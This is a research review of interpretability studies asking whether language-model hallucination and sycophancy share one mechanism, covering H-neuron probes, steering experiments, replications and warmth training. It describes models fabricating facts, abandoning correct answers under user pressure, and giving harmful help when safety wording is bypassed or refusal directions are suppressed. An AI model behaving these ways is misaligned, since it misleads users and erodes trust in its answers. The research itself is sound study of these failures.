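Gao and colleagues asked a model questions from TriviaQA, ten times each, and kept 1,000 that it answered correctly every time and 1,000 that it answered wrongly every time. They left out questions to which it replied "I don't know", so the wrong answers were all fabrications. GPT-4o then marked the words that carried the factual claim, such as "Lisbon" in "The answer is Lisbon".

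Next, they measured how much each neuron contributed while the model produced those words. Each neuron adds its own list of numbers, or vector, to the output of its layer. The contribution of neuron *j* at token *t* is

share(*j*, *t*) = ‖*h*ⱼ(*t*)‖ ÷ ‖*h*(*t*)‖

where *h*ⱼ(*t*) is the vector that neuron *j* adds by itself, *h*(*t*) is the sum of the vectors from all the neurons in the layer, and the double bars stand for a vector's length. If a neuron's vector has length 0.2 and the layer's output has length 40, the neuron's share is 0.5%. The shares can add up to more than 100%, because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel out. The measure also ignores direction. A large share shows that a neuron is adding a lot, not that it is pushing the model towards a false answer.

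For each response, the researchers averaged every neuron's share over the answer words and, separately, over the remaining words. They then trained a probe to separate the answer words of fabricated responses from everything else, including the answer words of correct responses. The probe gives each neuron a weight, and a penalty on the total size of the weights forces most of them to exactly zero. The neurons with positive weights, which make the probe more likely to predict a fabrication when they contribute more, are called "hallucination-associated neurons", or H-neurons. The probes kept between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons, depending on the model.

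The researchers tested the probes on new responses, half of them fabricated, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. For comparison, they trained other probes on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. These are the results for four of the six models, with the random neurons' accuracy in brackets:

| Model | Trivia | Biomedical questions | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6% (65.2%) | 72.0% (61.8%) | 95.9% (58.2%) |
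| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% (68.4%) | 74.3% (66.9%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 78.4% (61.7%) | 75.5% (59.4%) | 91.1% (80.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% (56.1%) | 66.0% (52.9%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |

In all six models, the H-neurons did clearly better than random neurons on trivia and biomedical questions. On questions about invented things, such as a medicine that doesn't exist, the results ranged from nearly perfect to worse than guessing. Even the high scores are hard to interpret. These questions have no correct answer, so an honest response has to decline or point out the problem, and a probe could do well just by telling refusals from answers.

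### Turning the neurons up and down

The researchers then multiplied the H-neurons' activations by a factor between 0, which silences them, and 3, which triples them. They measured the effect on four tests of over-compliance:

- False premises: the model gets a question that assumes something false, such as one about cats' feathers. It fails if it answers without correcting the assumption.
- Misleading context: the model reads a passage with false statements, for instance about Marie Curie. It fails if it bases its answer on them.
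- User doubt: the model answers correctly, and the user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" It fails if it ends up with a wrong answer.
- Harmful requests: the request comes with wording meant to get past the model's safety training. The model fails if it helps.

Compliance generally rose with the factor, by an average of about 3.0 percentage points per unit in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones, or roughly 9 and 7 points between silencing the neurons and tripling them. The rise was not always steady. As the factor increased, Gemma-3-4B, the smallest model, gave way to user doubt more often at first and then less often. Gao and colleagues suggest that strong amplification may push a model's activations outside their usual range.

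The researchers interpret fabrication as another form of over-compliance. In their view, a model that invents an answer is meeting the user's unspoken expectation of getting one, and they compare this to people who lie to be socially acceptable. They accept the argument by Kalai and colleagues that models learn to guess, but they treat guessing as one way of complying.

### From shared neurons to one mechanism

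The inference to a single mechanism can be set out in five steps:

1. A small set of neurons is more active when a model fabricates.
2. Those neurons help to cause the fabrication.
3. Amplifying those neurons makes the model more compliant, and amplifying other neurons does not.
4. The four tests measure one tendency, which is to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety.
5. Therefore, fabrication and compliance come from one mechanism.

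Gao and colleagues don't lay out their reasoning this way, but their conclusion depends on all four premises. For example, if the neurons only accompanied fabrication without causing it, their effect on compliance would explain little about why models fabricate.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. The researchers scaled all the H-neurons at once, so some of them might affect fabrication while others affect compliance. To rule this out, someone would have to scale them one at a time or in small groups and check that the same ones affect both.

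### Whether a few neurons stand out

In September 2026, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues re-examined the H-neurons in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, using Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of that model. The neurons again predicted which answers were wrong. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes for Gemma scored 0.81 on trivia, 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.63 on questions people had typed into a search engine.

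However, the selected neurons were largely interchangeable with others. Across the three sets of questions, the probes selected 22 neurons, and the activity of 19 of them correlated strongly (above 0.7) with that of a neuron the probe had not selected. When two neurons carry nearly the same information, the penalty leads the probe to keep one and drop the other more or less arbitrarily.

The selection of neurons was also unstable. When Cavus and colleagues refitted the probe on resampled data, two runs shared on average only 45% to 69% of the neurons selected in either. When they used a different penalty, which spreads weight across similar neurons instead of picking one, at most a quarter of the H-neurons were among the top neurons.

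An independent replication, logged online in *Week 2* (March 2026), found 38 H-neurons in Gemma 3 4B. The neuron with the largest weight was a poor predictor by itself and dropped out under a stronger penalty. Under a weaker penalty, the signal was spread over 219 neurons, according to a later summary, *Core story*.

In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found the signal spread even more widely across neurons in four models that answered medical questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe on 500 random neurons from one layer scored 0.859, while their best probe scored 0.863. Selected neurons outperformed random ones mainly in sets of fewer than about 50. This fits the original comparison, in which the random sets were small. The choice of neurons matters when a probe can use only a few dozen, but hardly matters when it can use a few hundred.

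The signal also varies with the task. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained each probe on one of six subjects and tested it on all six. Probes scored an average of 0.78 on the subject they were trained on and 0.56 on the others. In one model, neurons that predicted wrong answers about flaws in computer code predicted right answers about morality.

This is weaker evidence against a common signal for fabrication than it seems. Several of the tasks were classification tasks, such as labeling the tone of a sentence from financial news, and choosing the wrong label is not much like inventing a birthday. Probes transferred better between sets of factual questions. In the September re-examination, the trivia probe scored 0.87 on biomedical questions.

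H-neurons predict fabrication, but they seem to be a sample from a much larger group that carries similar information. Their overlap with compliance would be remarkable if only 38 neurons carried this information, but if hundreds or thousands do, some of them are likely to affect other behaviours too.

### Whether the neurons cause fabrication

*H-Neurons* does not report whether scaling the neurons changed how often the models fabricated on ordinary questions. The test of false premises comes closest, because a model that describes a cat's feathers has to invent details, but the idea that the cat has feathers came from the user. Trivia scores could also show only so much, because the researchers selected the neurons using a penalty whose strength they chose partly to keep performance on TriviaQA high when the neurons were silenced. This favours neurons the model can lose without giving fewer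 correct answers.

Three later studies measured the effect on wrong answers more directly. When Cavus and colleagues silenced Gemma's H-neurons, its accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. Silencing random neurons in the same layers gave 48.2%, and doubling the H-neurons' output gave 49.0%. They take the fall as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect. But their significance test compared the silenced model with the normal one. It didn't test the difference between silencing H-neurons and silencing random neurons, which was only one percentage point.

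Silencing the neurons lowered the model's accuracy, which also seems to conflict with the claim. If the neurons produced false answers, silencing them should not make the model less accurate. One possible explanation is that the scoring counted "I don't know" as wrong. Without the neurons, the model might have abstained on questions where it would otherwise have guessed, including some it would have guessed correctly. It would then have fabricated less even as its accuracy fell. The study did not count abstentions separately, so this explanation is speculation.

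Vaddi and Vaddi scaled H-neurons in three models by factors from 0 to 3. Silencing them changed the rate of wrong answers by about 0.2 percentage points, and no factor changed it by a full point. Vankadaru and colleagues compared steering the predictive neurons with steering random ones in 16 combinations of model and question set, and found no significant difference in any. Some combinations had too few wrong answers to detect a modest effect, and the researchers steered only one layer at a time.

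Most of the questions in these two studies had a fixed set of possible answers. A model that has to pick A, B, C or D will always give an answer, so these tests could miss neurons that make it invent one when it would otherwise decline. A researcher could test this better by scaling the H-neurons while asking about the invented medicines from the original study, then counting how often the model makes something up instead of declining. Gao and colleagues used those questions only to test detection. Until someone runs this experiment, there is little evidence that H-neurons cause models to fabricate when the user has suggested nothing false.

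### Whether other neurons would have the same effect

Tripling the output of any group of neurons might disturb a model enough to make it easier to mislead. *H-Neurons* compares H-neurons with random ones for detection but not for any of the four compliance tests. The replication in *Week 2* supplies that control for two of them. The table gives the change in Gemma 3 4B's compliance between silencing the neurons and tripling them:

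| Test | 38 H-neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading context | Up 6.3 points | Almost no change |
| False premises | Up 4.8 points | About 1 point or less either way |
| Harmful requests, with full-length replies | Up 3.0 points, not significant | Not tested |
| User doubt | Not tested | Not tested |

Given misleading context, the model followed the false passage 64.2% of the time with the H-neurons silenced and 70.5% with them tripled. Scaling any of eight random sets of neurons instead left the rate at about 66%. This is good evidence that the effect is not just the result of disturbing the model. The evidence would be stronger if the random neurons had normally contributed as much as the H-neurons, since tripling a neuron that contributes almost nothing has almost no effect. According to the log, nobody had yet checked whether the amplification made the model worse at other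 tasks.

The result on harmful requests changed when the replication used longer replies. The original study cut each reply off at 256 tokens. Gemma often wrote a long moral disclaimer before giving harmful help, so the cutoff removed the harmful part before the reply was judged. Disclaimers were longest when the H-neurons were silenced, so the cutoff hid the most harmful content in that condition and made silencing appear to make the model safer. Compliance rose by 6.2 points with the cutoff and by 3.0 points without it, and the smaller rise was not statistically significant.

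In the full replies, amplification seemed to change how the model helped more than how often it helped. The amplified model gave fewer disclaimers and endorsed the request more openly. *Core story* compares two ways of grading the same replies, and harmful replies became significantly more common under only one of them. Under the other, the most fully helpful replies did become more common.

These figures come from one small model, while the original study tested six. Still, they support the premise about compliance well for false premises and misleading context, but leave it doubtful for harmful requests. The user-doubt test lacks a control, and this gap matters most because that test is the closest to sycophancy.

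### Whether the four tests measure one tendency

Helping with a harmful request, answering from a false passage and abandoning a correct answer can all be called compliance, but a model may be doing something different in each case. Chen and colleagues found, for example, that a user who states an opinion and a user who only expresses doubt influence a model largely through different attention heads. H-Neurons uses only an expression of doubt in one of its tests and a false statement in two others.

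Other work suggests that attention heads matter more than H-neurons when a model gives in to a user's doubt. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) could steer this behaviour most effectively through a small number of heads in the middle layers, which attended unusually strongly to the user's words of doubt. Gao and colleagues examined only neurons, which process the information at each position after attention heads have gathered it. H-neurons might therefore influence the outcome without being the main cause.

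Pandey offers a separate argument for shared parts, based on heads that respond both to false statements and to users' false opinions. But his results also show that a shared part can carry different information in different tasks. When users gave opinions on contested matters with no right answer, many of the same heads were involved, but their signal pointed in an unrelated direction. The H-neuron measure ignores direction, so it can't show whether a neuron contributes the same thing to fabrication and to compliance.

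Another problem with the test of misleading context is that following the context is often right. If a user pastes in this year's staff list and asks who runs the sales department, a model should give the name on the list even if its training text named someone else. FaithEval, the benchmark Gao and colleagues used, counts the answer from the passage as correct, so their compliance rate on this test is the benchmark's accuracy score. Amplifying H-neurons might make a model more likely to accept false information, or just more likely to use the text it is given.

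Individual items from the replication don't fit a simple increase in obedience either. *Swing Characterization* breaks down the 1,000 misleading passages. The model followed 600 of them at every setting and rejected 262 at every setting. Its answer changed on the other 138, moving towards the passage in 94 cases as the factor rose, but away from it in 32. Some of those 32 may have been so close that any change would have switched the answer, though they could also mean that the neurons carry something other than deference to the text.

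### Other things the neurons might carry

H-neurons might push a model to give some answer, whatever the user wants. That would explain why a model with these neurons amplified describes a cat's feathers instead of objecting, and perhaps why it gives fewer disclaimers. It could also explain why the neurons are more active during wrong answers than right ones, since a model that doesn't know the answer needs a stronger push to overcome its tendency to decline. The known-name features in Claude 3.5 Haiku have a similar effect. But a push to answer doesn't explain why a model would follow a false passage or switch answers when a user doubts its first one, since the model would be giving an answer either way.

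Another possibility is that the neurons register uncertainty. They would then be more active when the model lacks the right fact. Amplifying them might make the model treat its own knowledge as less reliable, so that it leans more on the passage, the question's assumption or the user's objection. This would explain the results of three of the four tests. It doesn't obviously explain the fourth, on harmful requests, but the replication found the least reliable effect there. A more uncertain model should also say "I don't know" more often, and nobody has reported that amplifying H-neurons has this effect.

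These readings make different predictions about an invented medicine. One user could ask who makes it and say that she badly needs a name. Another could ask the same question but say that she is checking whether the model admits ignorance, and hopes it will. If a model that registers more uncertainty also abstains more, amplifying the H-neurons should have these effects:

| What the neurons carry | User who needs a name | User who hopes for "I don't know" |
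|---|---|---|
| A tendency to satisfy the user | More invented names | More abstentions |
| A push to give some answer | More invented names | More invented names |
| Uncertainty | More abstentions | More abstentions |

The four original tests can't distinguish the first two readings as clearly, because in most of them supplying an answer also satisfies the request. The neurons might also carry a mixture of signals, especially since the probe selected them as a group and each one only had to improve the probe's predictions a little.

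### Pleasing before there is anyone to please

Gao and colleagues also asked whether H-neurons come from post-training. They applied the probes they had trained on chat models, unchanged, to the corresponding base models. The probes still beat guessing in all six base models, and on trivia they scored above 0.86 for the two Mistral models, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

Post-training had also changed the H-neurons' weights less than those of most other neurons. In a ranking of Mistral-Small's neurons from most to least changed, the average H-neuron was about 97% of the way down. In most of the other models, the average was above 58%, a weaker but still significant tendency.

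If the neurons predate training on human preferences, it is unclear in what sense they could encode a wish to please. Gao and colleagues trace the tendency to next-token prediction, which rewards fluent text whether or not it is true, so a model must often guess at facts it doesn't have. On their account, the model first learns to produce whatever fits the text, and this later appears as a readiness to give users what they ask for.

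This is a reasonable account of why base models fabricate, and it is consistent with Kalai and colleagues' argument about pretraining. But it uses the word "compliance" too broadly. In Gudjonsson's sense, a compliant person wants to please somebody or avoid a conflict. A base model that completes "Adam Kalai's birthday is" with a date is doing neither. If compliance includes producing any text that fits what came before, then fabrications and correct answers are both compliance by definition.

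A base model probably learns to imitate agreeable speakers before anyone rewards it for pleasing people, because pretraining text is full of people agreeing with each other. A defender of the account could point this out, but imitating an agreeable speaker is different from guessing a date when the training text contained no pattern for learning it, and the two could still depend on different parts of the network.

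The neurons predicted wrong answers before post-training, but the researchers did not scale them in the base models, so the evidence doesn't show whether they also affected compliance at that stage. Post-training could have left the neurons almost unchanged while altering how the rest of the network uses their output. Something similar seems to have happened to Gemma 2's signal for unfamiliar names.

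Researchers could settle this by giving a base model an unfinished transcript in which one speaker correctly names Canberra as Australia's capital and another objects that it is Sydney. They could amplify the H-neurons and see what reply the model writes for the first speaker. If the speaker backs down more often, and amplifying matched random neurons has no such effect, the neurons' link with agreement predates any training on human preferences. If amplifying the H-neurons has this effect only in the chat model, the link probably arose in post-training.

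## Evidence that fabrication and compliance can be changed separately

*H-Neurons* argues that a single tendency to comply produces both fabrication and sycophancy. If so, changing one should usually change the other. Some researchers have tested parts of this idea by building separate controls inside one model. Others have trained models to be more agreeable and then counted their factual errors.

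### Two controls in one model

Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt to change fabrication and compliance separately, in *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering*. They had two open Google models, Gemma 3 12B and the medically specialised MedGemma 1.5 4B, answer questions about hospital records. They built one control to reduce hallucination and another to reduce sycophancy.

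They started with pairs of texts that shared a record and a question but ended differently. In one pair for hallucination, Jane Doe's record lists an allergy to the painkiller Percocet, and the question is whether the record supports an allergy to naproxen. One ending says that the record doesn't mention naproxen. The other begins "You are right" and says she is allergic to it.

The researchers ran 140 pairs per behaviour through each model and trained a small probe on every attention head to tell the good endings from the bad ones. They took the heads with the most accurate probes and kept those whose removal reduced the behaviour. They then subtracted each head's average output on the bad endings from its average on the good ones. Adding the resulting direction while the model writes pushes it towards the good kind of answer.

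They then scored how separate the two controls were, from 0 to 100:

| Measure | MedGemma 1.5 4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| How little the two sets of heads overlap | 97.6 | 85.7 |
| How far each control affects only its own behaviour | 79.3 | 50.0 |
| Average, including two geometric measures | 87.0 | 77.3 |

The low overlap between heads is weaker evidence than it looks. Each model has hundreds of heads, and the paper's worked example keeps only four for hallucination. Even random sets that small would rarely overlap. The selection may also have kept one of several similar heads and dropped the rest, as happened when probes picked out H-neurons.

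Tripathi and colleagues rightly treat the effect on behaviour as the decisive measure. The controls were fairly selective in MedGemma, but in Gemma 3 12B, steering against one behaviour also affected the other.

A bigger problem is that the study counts agreeing with a false claim as hallucination. The bad ending in the naproxen example agrees with one, and the test questions have the same problem. In one "hallucination" question, the user says that Jane Doe's hospital service is Endocrinology and that the model's answer, Medicine, is wrong. In the matching "sycophancy" question, the user makes the same false claim and tells the model to change its answer and agree. A model that repeats "Endocrinology" in either case has not invented anything, because the user supplied it. In Gudjonsson's interview, both failures would be closer to accepting a misleading question than to adding false details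 in free recall.

The method also does not target ordinary fabrication. Detectors check the user's latest message and turn on the steering when they find a false claim or pressure. On ordinary questions, the hallucination detector turned on only about 4% of the time and the sycophancy detector about 2%. If a user asked for an obscure person's birthday and the model made one up, the hallucination control would therefore normally be off.

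The controls help a model withstand pressure. Without steering, MedGemma eventually gave in during 570 of 600 increasingly insistent conversations. Steering made it hold out longer in 551 of them and give in sooner in 12.

In the study's comparison of unsteered models, when a user first challenged the right answer, Gemma 3 12B scored 0.1 out of 1 on the sycophancy wording and 0.7 on the hallucination wording, while a DeepSeek-R1 model with 14 billion parameters scored 1.0 and 0.2. Neuropsychologists look for this kind of reversal in a double dissociation, though the result here rests on ten patient records. Since both wordings contain a user's false claim, the result suggests that models can give in to users for different reasons, but it doesn't separate giving in from fabricating.

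### Different kinds of sycophancy

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) split sycophancy into agreement and praise in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. If a user says that 18 − 12 is 5, a model could call the user brilliant and still answer 6, or it could accept 5 without flattery. They also compared agreement with false claims, which they call sycophantic agreement, with agreement with true ones.

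They used arithmetic and simple factual questions that the model answered correctly when asked neutrally. For each behaviour, they calculated a direction by subtracting the model's average activations when the behaviour was absent from its average activations when it was present. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for those at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

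In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the direction for agreeing with true claims and the direction for agreeing with false claims were almost identical, with a similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat after layer 30. The activations therefore seem to reflect agreement in general before they reflect whether the claim is true. The direction for praise had a similarity to both that stayed below 0.2.

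Steering confirmed much of this separation. The table gives the average change across layers, in percentage points:

| Model and behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The behaviours were less clearly separated in Llama. Steering praise changed another behaviour by 7.9 points, which is more than sycophantic agreement changed when it was steered directly. But steering praise changed praise itself about five times as much as it changed the other behaviour.

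Vennemeyer and colleagues also explain why earlier researchers could control "sycophancy" with a single direction. A direction computed from a mixture of behaviours overlaps with the direction for each one, so adding it changes all the behaviours. If H-neurons are a mixed group, amplifying them could likewise change several behaviours that have no common source. The study doesn't test fabrication itself, since it mostly used questions whose answers the model knew.

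Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, divided agreement further into factual and opinion cases. In the factual cases, the model corrects a user's false claim but gives way when the user pushes back. In the opinion cases, it stays neutral on a contested matter but adopts the user's view after pushback. In both kinds of case, the users push back with phrases from the same list of ten.

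The answer depended on the model. In Gemma 3 12B, the directions for the two kinds of sycophancy had a similarity of 0.84, and in Llama 3.1 8B, −0.11. Probes gave the same picture. The table shows how well a probe trained on one kind detected each kind, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5:

| Probe trained on | Gemma, factual | Gemma, opinion | Llama, factual | Llama, opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
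| Factual sycophancy | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion sycophancy | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.92 |

The two kinds of sycophancy were not fully independent, even in Llama. Steering with the matching direction changed factual sycophancy by 22 points and opinion sycophancy by 59, while steering with the other direction still changed them by 11 and 19 points. Treating them separately still helped. Baez and colleagues could reduce opinion sycophancy to 14% with one combined direction before the answers became too unclear to count, and to 7% with two directions.

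Gemma 3 12B is also the model in which Tripathi and colleagues' controls interfered with each other. Perhaps it has an unusually general signal for giving in, but the two studies used different methods and the overlap may be a coincidence.

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, tried to separate three reasons for agreeing: to keep the relationship harmonious, to win approval through flattery, and to avoid conflict. They put Gemma 2 9B into 948 situations involving social pressure and used system prompts to give it a personality that matched each reason. A second language model that read only the replies identified the condition 57.8% of the time. Probes on Gemma's activations identified it every time from layer 14 onwards.

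That perfect score isn't surprising, because each personality had its own system prompt, and activations reflect the text a model has read. When Jain and colleagues removed the personalities and relied on the situations alone, the probes were still right 96.7% of the time. But the situations also differed in wording, and the researchers acknowledge that the probes may have detected those differences.

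They write in their abstract that the three modes rely on "distinct attention circuitry", but their results show mostly shared heads. Of the 96 heads they examined, 26 mattered more for keeping harmony than for the other two modes, and none mattered specifically for flattery or avoiding conflict. So two behaviours can be clearly distinguishable in a model's activations even though largely the same components produce them. This is a reason to be cautious about claims of separate mechanisms based on probes or the angle between two directions.

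### Comparing fabrication with sycophancy

In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared hallucination and sycophancy across a whole model, Gemma 2 2B. They grouped its features into 270 clusters and labelled each cluster by what it seemed to do. They class hallucination as a failure in how a model represents facts, and sycophancy as a failure to control its behaviour. When the model was sycophantic or failed to refuse a harmful request, its activity departed from normal mainly in the clusters labelled as controlling behaviour.

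Fabrication also divided into two patterns. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, false answers came with strong retrieval of associated facts and weak checking, which resembles a failed check in strategic retrieval. On plain factual questions, the clusters that retrieve facts worked together poorly, which resembles a failed search.

These comparisons show which clusters were more or less active, and that depends partly on the questions. Sun and colleagues used different question sets for different failures, so some of the contrast between fabrication and sycophancy may come from differences between the questions.

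In *SteeringSafety* (2025), steering that reduced hallucination generally had few side effects on other behaviours, although some hallucination steering caused erratic changes in social bias and political views in two of the models. Suppressing refusals, by contrast, made models more sycophantic. This suggests that sycophancy is more closely tied to helping with harmful requests than to fabrication. The paper doesn't show that researchers can reduce sycophancy without changing fabrication, so it provides only half of a double dissociation.

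### Training a model to be warm

Another way to test whether models fabricate to please is to train a model to be more pleasing. If the hypothesis is right, the model should make more things up, even when the user has expressed no view.

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style without changing their content. They trained five models, ranging from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

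The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals when a question contained no sign of the user's beliefs or feelings. The difference was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness but stated no belief.

As a control, the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models did about as well as the originals or better, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the errors. The warm replies were shorter, but length doesn't explain the errors either, because the difference was still 7.0 points after the researchers adjusted for it.

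The extra errors on plain questions are the best evidence so far that one kind of training can increase both failures. But an error isn't always a fabrication, and some of the questions were about conspiracy theories and popular misconceptions. The trivia questions come closest to testing fabrication, and errors on them increased the least, by 4.9 points.

Warmth training made models more agreeable and less accurate, but they refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. This fits poorly with the idea of a general tendency to over-comply, which *H-Neurons* extends to harmful requests.

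Narrower training has had a smaller effect. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes fine-tuning four models on sycophantic answers about politics and about research on language technology. Their scores on several measures of misalignment, including TruthfulQA, worsened by less than five points, while the warm models' errors on TruthfulQA rose by 8.4 points. Learning to share a user's opinions may therefore harm accuracy less than learning a generally warm manner. But a change of less than five points could still be as large as the effect on trivia, and the two studies trained different models.

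Training a model to win a grader's approval can also raise its rate of false claims. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports that when Qwen3-8B was trained to score well with another language model that judged the overall quality of its answers, the share of incorrect claims in its long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. Rewarding factual accuracy instead lowered that share, and models trained this way learned to abstain when uncertain. The rise is small, and the judge may have rewarded a fluent or thorough style more than agreement with anyone.

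### A shared cause without a shared component

If warmth training increases both fabrication and compliance, it may do so by changing two separate parts of the model. Warm writing tends to avoid contradicting the reader, which could teach a model to accept a user's claims. It may also leave out doubts and qualifications, which could teach a model to give a definite answer when it should express uncertainty. Researchers could then reverse either change alone, even though the same training examples caused both.

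Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found that three small models developed most of their sycophancy before preference training, the stage many researchers blame, in which models learn from people's preferences between answers. The models' developers had released versions from every stage of training. Once the models had learned to imitate example answers to instructions, they already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training, on all three tests. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

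The different kinds of sycophancy didn't develop together. These are the rates for each model before and after training on example answers:

| Test | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B | SmolLM3 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer under pressure | 78% to 61% | 59% to 51% | 66% to 53% |
| Agreeing with the user's opinion | 72% to 80% | 72% to 85% | 71% to 92% |
| Protecting the user's self-image | 53% to 84% | 48% to 75% | 41% to 77% |

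The same training made all three models better at defending a correct answer but worse at challenging the user in other ways. A change in one overall level of sycophancy can't explain both effects. The first figure in each pair is less certain, because base models are hard to test in conversation and the researchers had to discard incoherent answers.

If these models are typical, human raters' preference for agreeable answers is not the main reason models agree with people. A shared cause of fabrication and sycophancy would more likely be the example answers or the original training text. Yang and colleagues did not measure fabrication, but example answers might teach both habits if they nearly always give users what they ask for.

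### Following both traits through training

Persona vectors, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, could help to find out whether the two traits rise together and whether they share a direction. A persona vector represents a trait as a direction in a model's activations. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes building one for sycophancy and one for hallucination:

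1. Give the model system prompts that ask for the trait and others that discourage it.
2. Have another model judge each reply, and keep the coherent ones that clearly show the trait or clearly don't.
3. Subtract the average activations for replies without the trait from the average for replies with it.

Besides steering with the vector, researchers can measure how far additional training moves a model's activations along it. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) did this for eight traits in models trained on false answers. The three traits that rose the most, none of which is eagerness to please, were dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people). They rose more when the training answers were more wrong.

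The direction for a trait can exist long before a model shows the trait reliably. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted working vectors from OLMo 3 7B within the first 0.22% of its pretraining. Vectors from such early versions, including the one for sycophancy, still steered the finished chat model. The early model had been trained on plenty of text by flatterers and could continue it, so it needed some way of representing how they write. It could have this representation without being sycophantic towards anyone itself.

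The way these vectors are made complicates comparing fabrication with pleasing. According to *Steering at the Source* (2026), the system prompts for hallucination begin by telling the model that it is a "Hallucination assistant", and the prompts for sycophancy follow the same pattern. A model that makes things up after such a prompt is following instructions, so both vectors might contain a signal for obeying an odd instruction, which could explain any similarity between them. A better hallucination vector would use false answers that the model gave to ordinary questions.

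The two vectors nevertheless had different effects when used during training. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) tested a technique that adds an unwanted trait's vector during fine-tuning so that training is less likely to build the trait into the weights. In all three models, using the hallucination vector sharply reduced the success of attacks designed to get harmful help, and it changed refusals more than it changed hallucination. The sycophancy vector reduced sycophancy more effectively than the hallucination vector reduced hallucination, but its effects on safety were small and inconsistent.

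If both vectors represented one tendency to comply, they should have affected refusals in similar ways. But the models were fine-tuned on different data for each trait. The hallucination data seems to have weakened refusals by itself, and the hallucination vector may just have prevented that damage.

### What a clean test would look like

None of these experiments changes ordinary fabrication and compliance with a user separately in the same model. In principle, interventions can be selective enough to do so. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that switching off neurons important for language tasks disrupted other language tasks by 20.4% but tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%.

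A clean test should measure fabrication with questions that suggest nothing false. Researchers could ask for real but obscure facts, such as the birthdays of little-known scientists, and tell the model that it may say it doesn't know. Questions about invented medicines are less suitable because they contain a false premise.

To measure yielding, the researcher would choose questions that the model almost always answers correctly and have a user insist on a particular wrong answer. The model would then have nothing to invent. The rest of the experiment could go like this:

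1. Use half of the questions to build a control for each behaviour. The fabrication control should compare invented answers with abstentions on similar questions, and the yielding control should compare giving way with standing firm.
2. Set the strength of each control so that both change their own target by about the same amount.
3. Apply each control to both tests, using the other half of the questions. Keep the steering on throughout, with no detector to switch it off.
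4. Repeat the tests with many random controls that alter as many components in the same layers, with similar normal activity.

A double dissociation would look something like this, with limits that the researcher had fixed in advance:

| Control | Invented birthdays | Giving way to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Against fabrication | Down 20 points | Changes by less than 3 points |
| Against yielding | Changes by less than 3 points | Down 20 points |
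| Random | Changes by less than 3 points | Changes by less than 3 points |

A control's lack of effect on the other behaviour is evidence that the two can be changed separately only if the control changes the behaviour it targets. Silencing H-neurons doesn't meet this condition, because it barely changed fabrication. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that the tendency to fabricate is spread over many more neurons than they altered.

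Besides measuring the drop in the targeted behavior, the researcher also has to count the correct answers lost to needless abstentions and check that the model can still admit a mistake. Tripathi and colleagues tested the latter by planting a wrong answer in 100 conversations and asking the steered models to look at the record again. Gemma never rejected the information in the record, and MedGemma rejected it twice.

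Random controls help show whether the choice of components matters, but they don't rule out general damage. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), removing targeted weights from one part of a small Gemma model left it writing only punctuation, while removing the same number at random did not. Researchers therefore need to check that each control leaves performance on unrelated tasks intact.

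The fabrication control might also reduce both behaviours while the yielding control reduces only yielding. In that case, yielding might depend on a general tendency to answer, which fabrication also needs, and on something that responds to the user. The test would need several models, since Baez and colleagues found two directions in Llama but nearly one in Gemma.

Applying the same controls to a warm model and the original it was trained from could help explain the effects of warmth training. If the fabrication control removed the warm model's extra errors on plain questions but not its extra agreement with false beliefs, and the yielding control did the reverse, then warmth training would be causing both problems by acting on separate components.
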